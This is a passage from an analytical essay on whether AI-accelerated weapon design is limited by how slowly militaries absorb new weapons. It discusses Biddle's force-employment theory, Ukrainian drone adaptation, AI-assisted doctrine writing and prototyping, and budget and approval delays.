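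### Stephen Biddle and the effect of a weapon

Getting a weapon earlier helps only as much as the force can achieve with it. If a new missile is twice as good as the old one but its crews can use only half its potential, it brings no improvement.

The political scientist Stephen Biddle made a broader version of this point in his 2004 book *Military Power*, arguing that results in land battles depend heavily on "force employment", the way armies use their soldiers and weapons. Weapons have become steadily more lethal since 1900, so soldiers must avoid exposing themselves to fire. Biddle calls the methods for doing this the modern system. The Ashbrook Center's *Transformation* quotes his definition, which includes cover, concealment, dispersion, suppressing the enemy with fire, independent movement by small units, and cooperation between different arms, as well as depth, reserves and the concentration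 of forces in selected places at a larger scale.

Biddle writes that the modern system "damps the effect of technological change." A gun with twice the range is devastating against men crossing open ground, but much less so against small groups who stay behind cover while their own artillery fires at the gun. In his view, fights between two armies that have mastered the system have changed surprisingly little, while armies that haven't mastered it suffer more as weapons improve. If he is right, faster design would bring modest gains against a skilled enemy and large ones against an unskilled one.

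The Gulf War of 1991 is the most disputed test of this theory. The American-led coalition had much better technology than Iraq and lost very few soldiers. Biddle attributes the low losses to the combination of Iraqi mistakes and coalition technology. Without the mistakes, he writes in a passage quoted in an H-Diplo/ISSF roundtable, "the outcome would have been far different in spite of the Coalition’s technology." But Lawyers, Guns & Money's *Biddle* (2006), a blog post that praises the book, notes that he also thought the technology would probably have won the war anyway. Both can be true if technology was enough for victory and Iraqi mistakes kept coalition losses low.

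A 2005 review of Biddle's book, also titled *Military Power*, summarizes him as giving force employment as big a role as numbers and technology. He is therefore a poor authority for the view that doctrine matters and weapons don't.

Michael Beckley disagrees about the underlying cause. In *Economic Development and Military Effectiveness*, he argues that economic development matters more to success in battle than a country's culture, education system or political institutions. If he is right, the countries best able to design weapons with AI would generally also be best able to use them. But France and Germany were both industrial countries in 1940, and development doesn't easily explain why they used their tanks so differently.

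Biddle's theory also covers only land battles, so it has little to do with a weapon like Polaris, which didn't depend on soldiers finding cover. Dupuy had a similar but stricter view. According to the Dupuy Institute, he counted only six tactical systems in history in which weapons and tactics clearly matched and brought decisive results with few casualties. By that standard, most useful weapons would count as poorly used.

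### Can absorption speed up as well?

The calculations so far use the historical pace at which organizations absorb innovations. Recent writing on AI and Ukraine gives reasons to think that this pace can change, in which case slow absorption would not necessarily cancel the gain from faster design.

Sarah Kreps, a political scientist at Cornell, argues in *AI on the Frontline* (2025) that the gap between technology and doctrine has shrunk "to months instead of years." One of her examples is Delta, Ukraine's software for combining information from drones, satellites and other sensors. Developers changed it while units were using it in combat, and updates arrived within days. She also describes an American soldier on exercise in the Pacific who paired a scouting drone with an attack drone without orders or training to do so.

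These examples show a shorter wait for first use, but they don't show sound doctrine arriving sooner. Kreps warns that adoption is running ahead of doctrine, training and oversight. India deployed an AI-based air defense system in 2024 before it had finished writing the procedures. The soldier's method worked without enemy jamming, and the unit had little time to test it under worse conditions. NATO members have different rules about how confident an AI system must be before anyone acts on its output. Fielding has become faster, but doctrinal lag may have stayed the same or grown. Most of her examples are also software, which a force can change without a factory.

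Clark, Crone and Patt make the strongest case for faster absorption in *The Quick and the Dead* (2026), a report for the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank. They argue that advantage increasingly depends on how fast a force learns rather than on the weapons it owns. In what they call "Adaptation in Contact", a force collects data from each engagement, uses it to change its software, equipment and tactics, and sends the tested changes to all its units before the enemy can react. This is different from deciding faster during an engagement, because the important changes happen between engagements.

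Their main example is Ukraine's fleet of sea drones. Small teams of operators and engineers used data from each attack to change the boats' hulls, payloads and autonomy, and helped keep the Russian Black Sea Fleet out of open water. A force organized this way learns as part of normal operations, and a faster designer shortens each round of changes. In podcast remarks published by JED (2026), Bryan Clark said that Ukraine has adapted faster than Russia and that both are now in "an adaptation competition."

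The example has limits, because a few teams with cheap boats can change their methods much more easily than a navy whose ships last for decades, and the teams' attacks didn't require hundreds of units to change together. Clark and colleagues accept that the United States lacks the right institutions. They blame the separation between those who fight and those who equip them, the barriers between operations and intelligence, and budgets based on predictions of what the force will need. These add weeks to review classified material, months to move money and years to get formal approval.

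To fix this, they want "digital rails," meaning channels that send combat data straight to engineers, simulations that test changes, and secure links that deliver updates within hours. Without these rails, they write, AI "simply thinks smarter or faster inside the same bottlenecks." Their report is evidence against the word "regardless" but not against the importance of organization. Prussia's neighbors had railroads too, but Prussia gained from its own because it had built an organization to use them. Building the American equivalent would itself be a large reform that takes time to absorb.

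### AI as an aid to doctrine and training

AI could shorten some parts of absorption directly. In KGUN 9's *How AI is helping US Army doctrine writers create training manuals faster*, a doctrine writer at Fort Huachuca, Arizona, said his office was about to publish FM 2-0, the Army's intelligence manual, after 11 months of work. Such manuals used to take two to two and a half years. If units with the unfamiliar weapon had to wait for a manual before they could train, finishing it 13 to 19 months sooner would cut the total from 15.5 years to about 14.

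AI probably explains only part of that saving, because the writers had been using it for about six months. The Army's main doctrine office makes more modest claims. In DVIDS's *Army doctrine writers embrace AI to speed knowledge to the force*, one of the office's writers talks of "shaving at the margins", and the office's example is a tool that finds historical illustrations in minutes or hours when a search could once take days. Checking remains slow, and Creed says people will review every line. An Army account by Randi Stenson describes an AI-generated test question that relied on an outdated manual. The person preparing the test caught the error only because they knew the subject.

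Training can delay units even after doctrine is published. The Army can publish short guidance when it wants to, such as the new 46-page *How The Army Fights*, which Peck (2026) describes in *Disrupt, Strike, Assault and Endure*. A brigade can read it in a day but needs months of practice to fight that way.

Simulation could help with the earlier problem of finding out what works. Four American officers (Silver, Sick and colleagues, 2026) suggest in *Cognitive Warfare and Organizational Design* that AI could play the enemy in war games, propose several plans and cut planning from days to hours. A staff could then try many more ideas before a weapon arrived. But simulations test only the ideas people choose to try, and in the 1930s players at the Naval War College apparently never tried having several carriers fight together.

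Staffs also need to absorb the planning tools they use. The Army has spent more than four years developing COA-GPT, a program that generates and compares battle plans, and still runs regular experiments with soldiers, according to the U.S. Army's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning*. Silver and colleagues think old habits are a large part of the problem, because people treat AI like a search engine and give up when the first answer is poor. They cite a civilian study in which people using AI finished 12 percent more tasks and worked 25 percent faster than those without it. Gains of that size would help a planning staff but would not shorten absorption from eleven years to one.

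AI inside a weapon might shorten training more. If a drone can steer itself through the last part of an attack, its pilot may need less practice, which would reduce the retraining time in the readiness calculation. Mechanics, supply staff and commanders would still need training. A pilot who seldom flies by hand may also be less prepared when the guidance fails, so some of the saved time would have to go into practicing for such failures.

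Quick prototypes are the most promising way for faster design to speed up learning. In *Coding Defense Solutions on the Fly with AI*, Sean Lavelle (2025), a US Navy engineer, describes a patrol aircraft crew member asking him at 9:04 in the morning for a program to plan flights against moving submarines. By his account, he sent back a working program by 12:40, with more than 5,000 lines of code written by AI. A first version used to take him a couple of weeks. He suggests that a program office could build three competing tools in 72 hours, let users try them for two weeks, and keep the ones that help.

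This would have suited the US Navy of the 1920s, which had to learn from one slow experimental carrier. But Lavelle's program is planning software, and he recommends starting with tools that can't endanger an aircraft if they fail. He ran thirty tests on the AI's code instead of the five he would have run on his own, and he expects security checks to become the main bottleneck. AI models have improved a great deal since he wrote, which should speed up coding further, but sailors will still need just as long to try the result at sea.

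Hardware trials could become cheaper too. Ordinary nuclear test vehicles cost $1 million to $2 million each, and the laboratories have to fit into the armed forces' crowded test schedule. NNSA's head expects vehicles like Aires Tide to cut the cost per flight perhaps tenfold and give the laboratories more freedom to choose when they test.

### Trust, careers, budgets and approval

Faster design does little to speed up some parts of absorption. Soldiers' trust has to grow through realistic trials, and a new officer specialty needs about twenty years to produce senior leaders. Neither delay applies to every new weapon, because a new model can keep software that soldiers already trust, and many new weapons can go to people in existing career fields.

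Budgets cause a different kind of delay. GAO writes that the Pentagon has an incentive to commit money quickly to large development contracts so that other programs don't get it, and that it often measures success by spending instead of delivery. Thousands of the Army's augmented-reality headsets are now going into storage. Under those incentives, a cheaper design process might just lead to more programs. Fixing this requires Congress and the Pentagon, not AI, to change how programs are funded, for example by paying for several small trials and canceling most of them.

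How long human approval takes is partly a choice, because commanders and lawyers could approve strikes faster by reviewing them less carefully, though this would make mistakes more likely. Annett and Giordano (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*, warn that competition with rivals can make institutions less patient with careful evaluation. They want doctrine to state where AI may inform or speed up a command decision, and to keep responsibility with the commander.

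Kreps proposes saving time by varying human review with a system's confidence. A force could allow immediate action when the system is highly confident, require a person to review less certain identifications, and collect more information when confidence is low. Much of the human work would then happen earlier, when commanders set the thresholds. They would have to recheck those thresholds whenever a new model changed what "highly confident" meant, so receiving new models faster would also create more of this work.
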